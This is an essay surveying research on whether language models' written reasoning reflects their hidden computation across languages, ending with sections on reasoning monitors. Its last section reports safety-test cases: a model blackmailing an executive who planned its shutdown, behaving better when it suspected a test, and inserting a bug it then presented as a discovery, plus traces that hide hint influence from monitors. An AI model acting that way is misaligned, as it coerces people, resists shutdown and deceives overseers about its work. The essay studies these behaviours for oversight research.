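Using the logit lens on maths raises a specific doubt, in addition to the general ones about decoding probes. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a problem on which the lens gave the correct answer a probability of 0.00 at the second step of a Qwen model's trace and 1.00 at the third. The reasoning was visible in the text, but the lens showed no gradual approach to the answer. The paper suggests that in such cases the lens may detect a commitment to the answer's token but miss information the model already has about the solution.

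The phrase "English-centered" is based mostly on the finding that hidden states in languages with more training data are more similar to those in English. Liu and colleagues measured this with the cosine similarity between the hidden states at the last token of each partial trace. Even Russian and Chinese, which don't use the Latin alphabet, were closer to English than Japanese, Telugu and Swahili were.

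The model's internal states might be similar in two languages only because they lead to the same correct answer. To test this, the researchers separated problems the model solved at least once in ten attempts from those it never solved. In German, the states were nearly as similar to the English ones for unsolved problems as for solved ones, especially early in the trace. In Thai, they were more similar for solved problems. In Swahili, similarity to English was low for both groups, and the states were relatively closer to those of other languages.

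The German result makes it unlikely that shared correct answers explain the similarity. A simpler explanation could also be that a German trace and an English one go through the same steps in the same order, whether or not those steps are right. Two texts with the same content should produce similar internal states even if neither language is the pivot.

The earlier objection also remains, that well-resourced languages may all resemble one another. Liu and colleagues do compare each language's similarity to English with its average similarity to the remaining languages, but the average can mislead. Suppose German has a similarity of 0.9 to English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese alike, and 0.6 to the other five languages. Its average over the nine languages other than English is then

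$$\frac{4 \times 0.9 + 5 \times 0.6}{9} \approx 0.73$$

English stands out at 0.9 against 0.73, but Spanish would stand out just as much if it were the reference. A fairer test would use each language as the reference in turn. The narrow cone that Holmström and colleagues describe could also make unrelated states look alike.

The experiments also don't alter the model's internal states. If the model works through German problems by way of English, copying states from its English run into its German run should help it solve them, and should help more than copying states from its Spanish run. Until someone tests this, the results support the claim that well-resourced languages share a process, but not the stronger claim that the process is "English-centered."

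### Writing on after the answer

The latent reasoning score assumes that a trace leads up to its answer. Many traces reach the answer early and then continue. Liu and colleagues ran into this when they compared three models with 32 billion parameters, all built on the same Qwen base. On English school maths, the results were:

| Model | Average accuracy over the cuts | Average in-text rate | Latent reasoning score |
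|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, without special training in long reasoning | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Qwen trained on R1's reasoning | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Nemotron | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

Nemotron often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of its trace and spent the rest going over it. Its score of 0.11 doesn't mean it computes less in its hidden states than the other two.

The invented model from earlier shows why. Suppose it writes exactly the same trace, then adds four times as much text checking its answer, while accuracy stays at 0.9. The original trace is now only the first fifth of the text, so its contribution shrinks from 0.29 to 0.06, and the checking adds nothing because the answer is already in the text. Average accuracy rises from 0.575 to 0.835. These numbers closely resemble Nemotron's, but the invented model reached its answer the same way as before.

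Liu and colleagues describe Nemotron as a product of reinforcement learning and suggest that this training makes models write their answers early. That description is doubtful, because Moshkov and colleagues, whom they cite for the model, describe supervised training on millions of solutions from R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. We therefore can't use the comparison to learn what reinforcement learning does.

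*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found the same pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning and in models trained on other models' traces. It covered eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The researchers collected 3,427 solutions from each and had another model mark every place where a possible answer appeared. People checked 426 of these marks and agreed with 94 per cent.

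More than 90 per cent of the passages between one answer and the next left the answer unchanged, whether right or wrong. Usually, under 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17 to 48 per cent of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models did more of this checking on easy problems than on hard ones.

The extra text may be more useful in training. When Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on traces with six answers instead of one, keeping the amount of text equal, accuracy rose by about 4 points. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers rather than corrections.

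In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) tested several rules for stopping a model once it has an answer. Across five models, including the three whose reasoning Liu and colleagues cut short, they found that 41 to 52 per cent of reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer. One rule repeatedly interrupts the model to ask for a trial answer and ends the reasoning when consecutive answers agree. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this rule saved 82 per cent of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 58 to 35 per cent.

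This result and the finding that models rarely change their answers concern different kinds of answer, so they don't necessarily conflict. Kang and colleagues counted answers that the models wrote unprompted, usually after finishing a line of reasoning. The stopping rule relied on answers that the model was forced to give partway through one. A model can give the same forced answer twice and still abandon it later. Min and colleagues got better results with a rule that also waits until the text has begun to repeat itself, which used 26 per cent fewer tokens on average without loss of accuracy.

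When researchers cut off a reasoning trace in any language and make the model answer, the answer shows what the model can produce from the text so far. It doesn't show that the model had already settled on that answer, or even computed it, before being asked for it.

### An early answer and an unfaithful trace

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to avoid this problem by reading the answer from the hidden states while the model kept writing. They trained a probe that combines the states from the whole trace so far and predicts which of four options the model will give as its final answer. They compared the probe with forced answers and with a monitor, a second model used to judge from the text whether the first has committed to an answer.

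The main models tested were the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could predict the final answer almost from the start, long before the monitor could detect it in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the monitor became more accurate together, closely in R1 and less closely in gpt-oss. This difference matches the one between school and competition maths, which was found using different tasks and a different method.

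Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of trace performative and count it as unfaithful because the model doesn't reveal how confident it already is. In one case, R1 had to say what the phrase "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence was above 90 per cent from the first step, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

Such a trace is misleading as a report on the model's confidence, but it may still describe the reasons for the answer accurately. In the boat problem, a model might compute 32 in its hidden layers by multiplying and subtracting, and then write out the same steps. A reader of the text would still learn how the model reached its answer.

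A trace can also be unfaithful when the answer forms late. Suppose the stray note with "answer: 40" leads the model to add the 4 kilometres, and 40 becomes the leading answer in its hidden states only after it has written the last sum. The timing looks normal, but the trace doesn't reveal the note's influence. An early answer is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an unfaithful trace. But a model that already has its answer can write steps that play no part in reaching it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* describes a case in which the lens showed a model committed to one answer while its written derivation arrived at a different value. Such a mismatch in content is much stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than a difference in timing.

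*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) goes further and treats hidden states as the main place where reasoning happens, with the text as a partial view of it. It correctly points out that hidden states often contain a decisive part of the computation before the text does. But on competition maths, the models that Liu and colleagues tested could seldom answer from a partial trace, so their hidden states at that point rarely held enough to produce the answer. Larger models can do more without writing, and they will be able to do more still as they improve.

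Some written steps also seem to accompany real changes in the model's internal answer. Boppana and colleagues looked for backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations in R1's traces. They found these less than half as often in traces where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout as in other traces.

An early answer can be provisional. In one trace, R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's top answer was at first the one for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 per cent as R1 worked through the options. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and both the probe's top answer and the answer in the text changed. The order of events doesn't show whether writing that sentence changed the answer or only recorded a change already made in the hidden states. Testing this would require altering the sentence and checking whether the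 answer changes with it.

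## How far answers depend on the written reasoning, language by language

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests that alter the written reasoning in different ways. The tests used English multiple-choice questions and a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic. The model is long out of date, but multilingual studies still use versions of the tests.

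### Four ways to damage a trace

- **Cutting.** The model sees only the start of its trace and has to answer.
- **Filler.** Dots replace the whole trace.
- **Mistakes.** A second model puts an error into one sentence, and the first model continues from there.
- **Rewording.** A second model paraphrases the start of the trace, and the first model continues from there.

If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is cut or has mistakes added, the model probably didn't need the text to reach it. The other two tests are for hidden uses of the text. If dots helped as much as words, the model would be using the extra tokens as time to compute. If rewording the text made the answers worse, some of the useful information might be in the choice of words, where a reader would miss it.

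In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two and correctly answered 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the trace, the model computed 6 per cent. That was not among the options, so it chose 4.67 per cent.

Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording it barely changed accuracy. The effects of cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it varied widely by task. Writing out the reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on school science questions. Without written reasoning, the model already got 96 per cent of the easier science questions right, compared with 28 per cent of the algebra problems.

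On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on its written reasoning when it can predict the answer without it. If so, this reliance should also vary between languages, because models have learned more in some languages than in others.

### Traces swapped between languages

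Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested six Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's reasoning, along with models from the Qwen 3 family. When they told the models to think in Bengali or Yoruba, no model wrote more than 20 per cent of its sentences in the requested language. Adding a prefix in that language raised the share to between 73 and 97 per cent, but often lowered accuracy.

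In a further test, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model received school maths problems in one language with a finished reasoning trace from another. With Telugu traces, its accuracy on Chinese problems dropped from almost 90 per cent to 40 per cent. With Chinese traces, its accuracy on Telugu problems rose from about 30 per cent to 87 per cent.

The answer largely follows the trace, whichever language the question is in. But a finished trace usually contains the answer, and the model may only have copied it. Swapping traces therefore supports the claim that Telugu traces contain worse reasoning more strongly than the claim that the model works through each step as it reads.

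The language of the question also had some effect. With the same Swahili traces, the model got 33 per cent of the problems right when the questions were in English and 26 per cent when they were in Swahili. Accuracy usually improved when the researchers translated Swahili or Telugu traces into English before inserting them. Zhao and colleagues infer that models make better use of English text. Machine translation may also have fixed some garbled sentences, which would help even a model with no preference for English.

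### A wrong number in the last sentence

To test reliance more directly, Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of each trace and counted how often the model gave that wrong number as its answer.

| Model | English | French | Chinese | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-trained Qwen, 7B | 56% | 46% | 71% | 59% | 53% |
| R1-trained Qwen, 14B | 26% | 54% | 54% | 62% | 59% |
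| R1-trained Qwen, 32B | 12% | 46% | 59% | 61% | 60% |
| R1-trained Llama, 8B | 52% | 42% | 63% | 44% | 33% |
| R1-trained Llama, 70B | 24% | 34% | 7% | 56% | 53% |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 2% | 6% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

They conclude that models rely more on their traces outside English. The two larger R1-trained Qwen models fit this conclusion well, but the 7B and 8B models do not. Chinese had the lowest figure in the 70B Llama model. Qwen 3 almost never adopted the wrong number in any of these languages.

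A model with a low figure may still be using its trace. The text before the last sentence may contain the right number, and a model that draws on the whole trace could reasonably answer with that number. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models depended less on the final part of the trace and more on the earlier parts. The 32B Qwen model could therefore be using more of its English traces.

They also removed a third of each trace and measured how much accuracy fell. In the R1-trained models, removing the last third generally reduced accuracy less than putting a wrong number in the last sentence. They suggest the model may finish the reasoning in its hidden states. Another possible explanation is that it finds the answer earlier in the text.

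Changes in accuracy are hard to interpret when the original trace is poor. In Telugu, the 32B model's accuracy rose from about 18 to 40 per cent when the last third of the trace was missing. The model had been relying on its full trace, which made its answers less accurate.

### Knowledge questions and reasoning questions

School maths can't show what happens when a model might simply remember the answer. In October 2026, Resck and colleagues compared questions that mainly require knowledge with questions that mainly require reasoning, using the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages. Four of the eight subjects, including world religions and clinical medicine, are in the knowledge group. The reasoning group consists of formal logic and three kinds of mathematics.

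The measure of each language's resource level was its number of tokens in CulturaX, a large collection of web text. English has about 2.8 trillion and Yoruba about 43,000, with Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili in between. The four models were Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

The researchers adapted Lanham and colleagues' four tests. They kept the first third of the trace, replaced every character with a dot, swapped one word for its opposite, or paraphrased the first three quarters and let the model write the rest. Their paraphrases changed so much of the text that they count this last test as a form of corruption. If $z$ is the probability of the model's original answer before the change and $z'$ the probability after it, reliance is

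$$\Delta \log p = \log z - \log z'$$

A drop from 0.9 to 0.3 gives log 3, or about 1.1. The logarithm matters because a plain difference can't exceed $z$, which tends to be lower in languages with little data.

The slopes below show how much models' reliance on the trace changes when a language has ten times as much text. A negative slope means models rely more on the trace in languages with less text.

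| Test | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | −0.08 | +0.24 |
| Dots | −0.15 | +0.08 |
| One word reversed | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| Paraphrase | −0.22 | −0.03 |

On knowledge questions, reliance on the written reasoning rose significantly as resource level fell in every test except the first. On reasoning questions, no test showed a significant rise. To test significance, Resck and colleagues reassigned the eight resource levels to the languages in all 40,320 possible ways and counted how often the slope of reliance against resource level was as extreme as the real one.

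Their most striking figures come from reversing one word. On knowledge questions, this moved the probability of 4 per cent of answers in English and 35 per cent in Yoruba. The threshold was low, as a drop of about 1 per cent of the original probability was enough to count. Far fewer answers changed outright. On world religions, 2 per cent did in English and about 10 per cent in Yoruba.

The contrast also appears when the same model answers the same question in both languages. On knowledge questions, the reversed word changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. On reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

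Average reliance is the share of answers that move multiplied by how far those answers move on average. On knowledge questions, only the share rose significantly as the language's resource level fell. On reasoning questions, the share rose too, but the answers that moved did so by less, so average reliance stayed flat.

The English figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers reversed one word and left the rest of the trace unchanged, whereas Lanham and colleagues let the model continue from the mistake. A trace with one wrong word may still argue for the original answer, or even contain it. If the answer in English doesn't change, the model could therefore be relying on the rest of the trace and not on memory. The test with dots avoids this problem because it leaves no text, and it also shows that reliance on the trace is greater in lower-resource languages.

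### The Reliance Hypothesis

Under the Reliance Hypothesis proposed by Resck and colleagues, a model relies more on its written reasoning when it has less stored information about a fact or more trouble retrieving it. For example, a wrong word in the trace won't change the answer if the model can recall in English which religion a festival belongs to, but it could if the model can't recall this in Yoruba and has only the trace to go on. Maths problems have to be worked out in any language, so the amount of training data in that language should matter less.

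The slopes fit this prediction. The researchers also expected confidence to explain the effect, with models relying more on the text in Yoruba because they were less confident in their answers. For the test that reverses one word, the slope on knowledge questions shrank by 87 per cent once they controlled for the probability of the final answer. That figure is imprecise because confidence and resource level rise together, and their effects are hard to separate with only eight languages.

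But confidence can't explain why the two kinds of question differ. It rose with resource level at almost the same rate on both, while reliance on the written reasoning changed mainly on knowledge questions.

There is another complication. Across the eight language averages, confidence and reliance had a correlation of −0.97 on knowledge questions when one word was reversed. Among the answers within a language, the average correlation was −0.01. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across groups disappears or reverses inside each group. Invented numbers for two languages show how it can happen:

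| | Confident answers that moved | Less confident answers that moved |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4 of 80 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Yoruba | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Both together | 12 of 100 (12%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

Within each language, less confident answers are no more likely to depend on the trace than confident ones. They seem almost three times as likely to in the bottom row only because most of them are in Yoruba, where answers at either confidence level depend more on the trace.

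Resck and colleagues argue that we should expect this if the cause applies to a whole language, such as a general lack of knowledge in Yoruba. But their hypothesis is about whether a model can recall a particular fact, which also varies within a language. In Yoruba, a model surely recalls some facts about religion better than others, and its answers should depend more on the trace when they rely on facts it recalls less well.

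The measure of confidence may obscure this. It is the probability of the answer after the model has written its trace, and half of these probabilities are practically 1. A model that didn't know the answer at first can still become certain of one by reasoning. The probability of the same answer before any reasoning would measure recall better. If that didn't predict reliance within a language either, the hypothesis would be doubtful.

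### Eight languages and many missing answers

Six of the eight languages have fairly similar resource levels, so the slopes depend heavily on Swahili and Yoruba. Those two also differ from the rest in other ways, such as how the models split their words into tokens. Comparing knowledge and reasoning questions partly controls for these differences, because a quirk of Yoruba that affects both kinds of question equally can't create a difference between them.

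Missing data is a bigger worry. The models produced a usable trace and answer for 97 per cent of the English questions but only 35 per cent of the Yoruba ones. Aya did so for only 4 per cent of the Yoruba questions. The Yoruba result covers only the usable outputs, and just 31 per cent of those answers were right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

When Resck and colleagues left out Aya and Llama, the two models with the most gaps, the knowledge slope for the reversed word shrank from −0.16 to −0.06 but stayed significant. The difference between the knowledge and reasoning slopes shrank from −0.17 to −0.06 and was no longer significant. The result was most robust in the test with dots, where the difference was significant in 19 of 21 versions of the analysis.

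The edits were also uneven across languages. The model that made them changed a single word, as instructed, in 67 per cent of English traces but in only about half of the Bengali and Swahili ones. Some of the other edits rewrote or shortened the trace, which would make answers in those two languages seem more dependent on it than they are. The main pattern remained when the researchers controlled for edit size.

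The models have at most 8 billion parameters and no special training in long reasoning. For models of this size, the direction of the effect on knowledge questions is therefore fairly well supported, but its strength is uncertain. If the hypothesis is right, a larger model that knows more in Yoruba should show a smaller difference between Yoruba and English.

### Why the maths results seem to disagree

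Zhao and colleagues report that answers to maths problems rely more on the written reasoning in other languages than in English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* suggests that Swahili answers depend more on complete reasoning traces. Resck and colleagues find no such trend on reasoning questions, most of which are mathematical.

Much of the conflict disappears when we compare models of similar size. English stands out in the R1-trained Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but not in the models with 7 and 8 billion, which are closest in size to the ones Resck and colleagues tested.

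Zhao and colleagues also mainly compare English with all other languages, while Resck and colleagues look for a trend across resource levels. Without English, the results for the 32B Qwen model show little sign of such a trend either. The wrong number became the answer in 46 per cent of cases in French, 59 per cent in Chinese, 60 per cent in Swahili and 40 per cent in Telugu.

That leaves the question of why English is different in the larger Qwen models. Without a trace, the 32B model did about equally well in English, French and Chinese. So it can't have adopted the wrong number so much less often in English because it could solve the problems in that language without writing anything down, as the Reliance Hypothesis would suggest.

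The model's English traces may repeat the right answer more often before the last sentence, or training on R1's reasoning may have made it check English text more carefully. Researchers could test the first explanation by changing every occurrence of the answer instead of only the last.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

In all of these tests, the researchers damage the trace and see whether the answer changes. To study disclosure, they instead add a hint to the question that points to a particular answer. They then pick out the cases in which the model switches to that answer and check whether the trace mentions the hint.

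In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added hints to English prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer. In others, the right option in every worked example was (A). Across 13 tasks, hints toward wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed the hint, and only one mentioned it.

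The explanations changed to suit the answer. Without a hint, Claude judged it plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen", because "the eighteen" refers to the 18-yard box. After seeing examples in which the answer was always (A), it chose (A), "implausible", and wrote that "eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in American football or golf. A reader of that explanation would have no reason to suspect that the order of the options had influenced the answer.

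Reasoning models disclose more, but the rate varies widely. Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. In their tests, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young used the same six kinds on 12 open models, and the rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did.

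Part of the variation comes from the scoring. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rate also depends on whether one checks the reasoning or the final answer. In a keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers did, so a user who sees only the answer misses most of the acknowledgements.

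How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the hint's content. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to R1. It acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6 per cent of cases but mentioned fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A single disclosure rate is therefore not very informative without a list of the hints tested.

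Asking a model afterwards to explain its answer is a poor substitute for reading the trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They planted a sentence in the trace telling the model to leave out an expected name, such as Einstein. The reason given was either that the model hated humans or something milder. Without the planted sentence, the expected name appeared in over 99 per cent of the lists. With the hateful reason in the trace, it appeared in 26 per cent of R1's lists and about 8 per cent of those from two Qwen 3 models.

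When the researchers asked why Einstein was missing, R1 gave the hateful reason in 5 per cent of cases, and the Qwen models in 1 and 18 per cent. Otherwise they gave explanations such as aiming for a variety of fields. The planted sentence was visible in the trace and clearly affected the list, but the models' later explanations usually left it out.

### How a trace can carry a hint without mentioning it

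Written reasoning that never mentions a hint may still affect the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) explain that a hint can affect the answer directly, or it can change what the model writes, which then affects the answer.

Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer when the model sees question $x$ and trace $c$. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint, and $c_h$ the trace that the model wrote after seeing the hint. Then

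$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

both averaged over many questions. In the boat problem, the stray note "answer: 40" led the model to add the 4 kilometres instead of subtracting them. Suppose the probabilities are as follows:

| Question | Trace | Probability of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | Subtracts 4 | 0.02 |
| With the note | Subtracts 4 | 0.10 |
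| Without the note | Adds 4 | 0.90 |

The direct effect is 0.08 and the indirect effect is 0.88. Nearly all of the note's influence passes through the wrong sum, although the trace contains no mention of the note.

Zaman and Srivastava measured both effects on three small models, using only traces that didn't mention the hint. When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, the indirect effect was positive for every model and question set. When the answer was in the metadata, the direct effect was usually larger than the indirect one, which suggests that the trace was more of a justification after the fact. For Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of metadata hints was negative, meaning the trace made the model less likely to give the hinted answer.

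The researchers used another model to spot mentions of the hint, and it found only 31 per cent of them. Some of the traces classified as not mentioning the hint may therefore have mentioned it. When the researchers kept only traces with none of the hint's words, many still passed a filler test, meaning the answer changed when dots replaced the text.

They also argue that many traces that omit the hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that affected an answer. When they sampled 16 traces per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor reached almost 90 per cent in Gemma-3-4B. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 16 traces would give $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or 89 per cent, if each had an independent 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor. Someone who reads a single trace would still miss the hint most of the time.

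Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the opposing side in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, arguing that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They would still use it for monitoring and communication, but not as an explanation without further checks. Zaman and Srivastava also want such checks, so the practical disagreement is small. The two groups differ mainly over whether an omission is enough to call a trace unfaithful. In the boat problem, a reader can catch the wrong sum whether or not we call the trace unfaithful, but can't learn from the trace that a note caused the error.

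Omissions like this are common in other languages too. Resck and colleagues cite a multilingual study by Onyame and colleagues (2026), in which nearly all traces omitted the misleading hints. This finding is compatible with models relying more on the trace in languages like Yoruba. If the Reliance Hypothesis is right, a hint in a Yoruba knowledge question should act more through the trace than the same hint in English, even if neither trace mentions it. Measuring the hint's direct and indirect effects in both languages would test this prediction.

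## What this means for monitoring a model's reasoning

A monitor is a person or a second model that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of deception, cheating or other harm. Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring as one layer of safety because a model that needs text to work out a complicated plan has to write the plan where someone can read it. They call this opportunity fragile because changes in training or design could remove it.

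For monitoring to work, the relevant steps must appear in the text in words the monitor can follow, and the monitor must judge them correctly. The text doesn't have to give a full account of the computation.

### Whether the steps reach the text

The argument from necessity covers only tasks that are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can test it by giving models simple hints, which give the answer away, and complex hints, which require a calculation. Dhoot repeated such an experiment on 11 models from six families in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. The models followed simple hints unfaithfully far more often than the baseline rate, but followed complex hints at close to that rate.

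Monitorability also depends on where the influence acts. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites results from MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark, in which monitorability was lower when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an extra condition shaped the steps before it. This fits Zaman and Srivastava's distinction between direct and indirect effects. If an influence bypasses the trace, a monitor may find no sign of it there.

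Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, scored traces from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility is whether the user could follow the text. Coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the scoring, using only traces that led to correct answers on hard benchmarks. As percentages of the top score, the averages were:

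| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

These are good results for models from 2025, but they measure default behaviour, not how a model behaves when it tries to hide something. A trace can also get the highest score for coverage while leaving out a hint that determined the answer, as long as it contains a complete argument for that answer.

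The legibility scale gives a score of 0 to any trace in a different language from the question, because Emmons and colleagues assume that the first person to check a trace is the user who asked. This rule had little effect on their results because their benchmarks are mainly in English. But the DeepSeek-trained Qwen model reasoned in French on only 3 per cent of French competition problems and in English on the rest. Under this rule, its legibility on those problems would be close to 3 per cent, even though a monitor that reads English could follow almost every trace.

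Some users never see the trace. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models provide only summaries of their reasoning, while Anthropic offers a mode that returns the raw text. Google's cloud service displays the full reasoning in its console but withholds it from programs that call the model. A French summary of an English trace might be easier for a French user to read, but it could drop a hesitation or correction that a monitor would need.

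### Whether the monitor judges the steps correctly

Even a complete and legible trace is of little use to a monitor that can't tell good reasoning from bad. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three models analyse code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the trace, the final answer and even a reference answer.

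For DeepSeek-14B, the jury matched the human label in 42 per cent of cases, whereas calling every analysis correct would have matched it in 53 per cent. Across the three models, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one that it missed, the model wrote that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. All three jurors accepted this, but the functions that measure and copy the text stop at the same null character, so the copy fits.

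A second human expert, given the same material as the jury, agreed moderately with the first, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The jury's agreement with either expert was only about 0.15. The material therefore contained useful information that the jury did not use.

In another experiment, a monitor identified the cases in which a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so this doesn't show that reading the reasoning helped. A fair test of monitoring has to compare a monitor that reads the reasoning with one that doesn't. It also has to be harder than existing monitoring benchmarks, since *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* reports that current models already get near-perfect results on them.

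### What an English pivot adds

None of these requirements depends on the hidden states and the text being in the same language. A pivot adds a problem when the meaning changes between the hidden states and the text, because the monitor may then misjudge why the model made a mistake. If a model represents "Ottawa" in its middle layers but writes 多伦多 (Toronto), a monitor could mistake a failure to produce the right word for ignorance or even an attempt to mislead. The language of the hidden states also matters for monitors that read them directly, because researchers often develop such tools on English text.

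### Monitoring in languages with little training data

Monitoring may work better in these languages. Resck and colleagues found that models rely more on their written reasoning for knowledge questions in languages such as Yoruba. The more an answer depends on that reasoning, the less of what produced it can be missing from the text. But the monitor also has to understand Yoruba, and the reasoning it reads is often poor.

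The largest multilingual test points to serious problems for monitoring. *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues) tested 16 models on questions in 13 languages. The right answer was A, but a hint pointed to C. The hint either named C directly or told the model to compute (K + Q) mod 4 and convert the result to a letter, without defining K or Q. When a model chose C, its trace hid or distorted the hint's role 95.9 per cent of the time on average. The failures were worst in low-resource languages.

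A monitor could still catch some of the cases behind that 95.9 per cent figure. In one example, Qwen3-32B ranked some chemicals correctly and arrived at A, then used the hint, set K and Q both to 1, and answered C. It invented its reason for choosing those values, but anyone who read the trace could see that the hint had changed the answer. Onyame and colleagues attribute 67 per cent of the failures to invented procedures. An example from gpt-oss-120b is more worrying, because the model rejected the hint in its trace and settled on A, but still answered C. A monitor would catch this only by comparing the trace with the answer.

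The rate may also be too high in the languages that models know least. A model that guesses among four options picks C, the hinted answer, a quarter of the time with or without the hint, so its trace has no influence to disclose. With the complex hint, answers in low-resource languages shifted more often to B or D, which neither the facts nor the hint supported. This suggests some of the failures come from confusion.

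These results don't necessarily conflict with Dhoot's, because Dhoot's result concerns how often models follow a hint, while the 95.9 per cent covers only cases in which they chose the hinted answer. Onyame and colleagues also found that models chose that answer less often when the hint was complex. Their complex hint can't be solved as written, so it doesn't require models to write out a real calculation.

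The study shows that models disclose hints poorly in many languages, which makes monitoring harder. It provides less evidence of how much worse a monitor does in Swahili than in English. To measure that, researchers could plant the same influence in both languages and compare how many cases a monitor catches at the same false-alarm rate. They could also translate the Swahili traces into English for the monitor, though this might remove distinctions such as that between an older and a younger brother.

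### Audits with the J-lens

A model's hidden states may contain what its text leaves out. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to look for unspoken concepts in safety tests of Claude models. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it reached the shutdown announcement.

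The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, a sign that the model had identified the scenario as artificial. To find out whether this affected its behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words from the hidden states. The model then wrote that it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 out of 180, up from 0. So some of its good behaviour depended on identifying the scenario as a possible test. A text monitor would have detected this in most of the unedited runs, because the model usually wrote that it was being tested.

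The lens adds more when the text leaves something out. Opus 4.5 received invented search results about its maker, Anthropic, and responded without mentioning them. While it read them, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". In another session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan, and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug.

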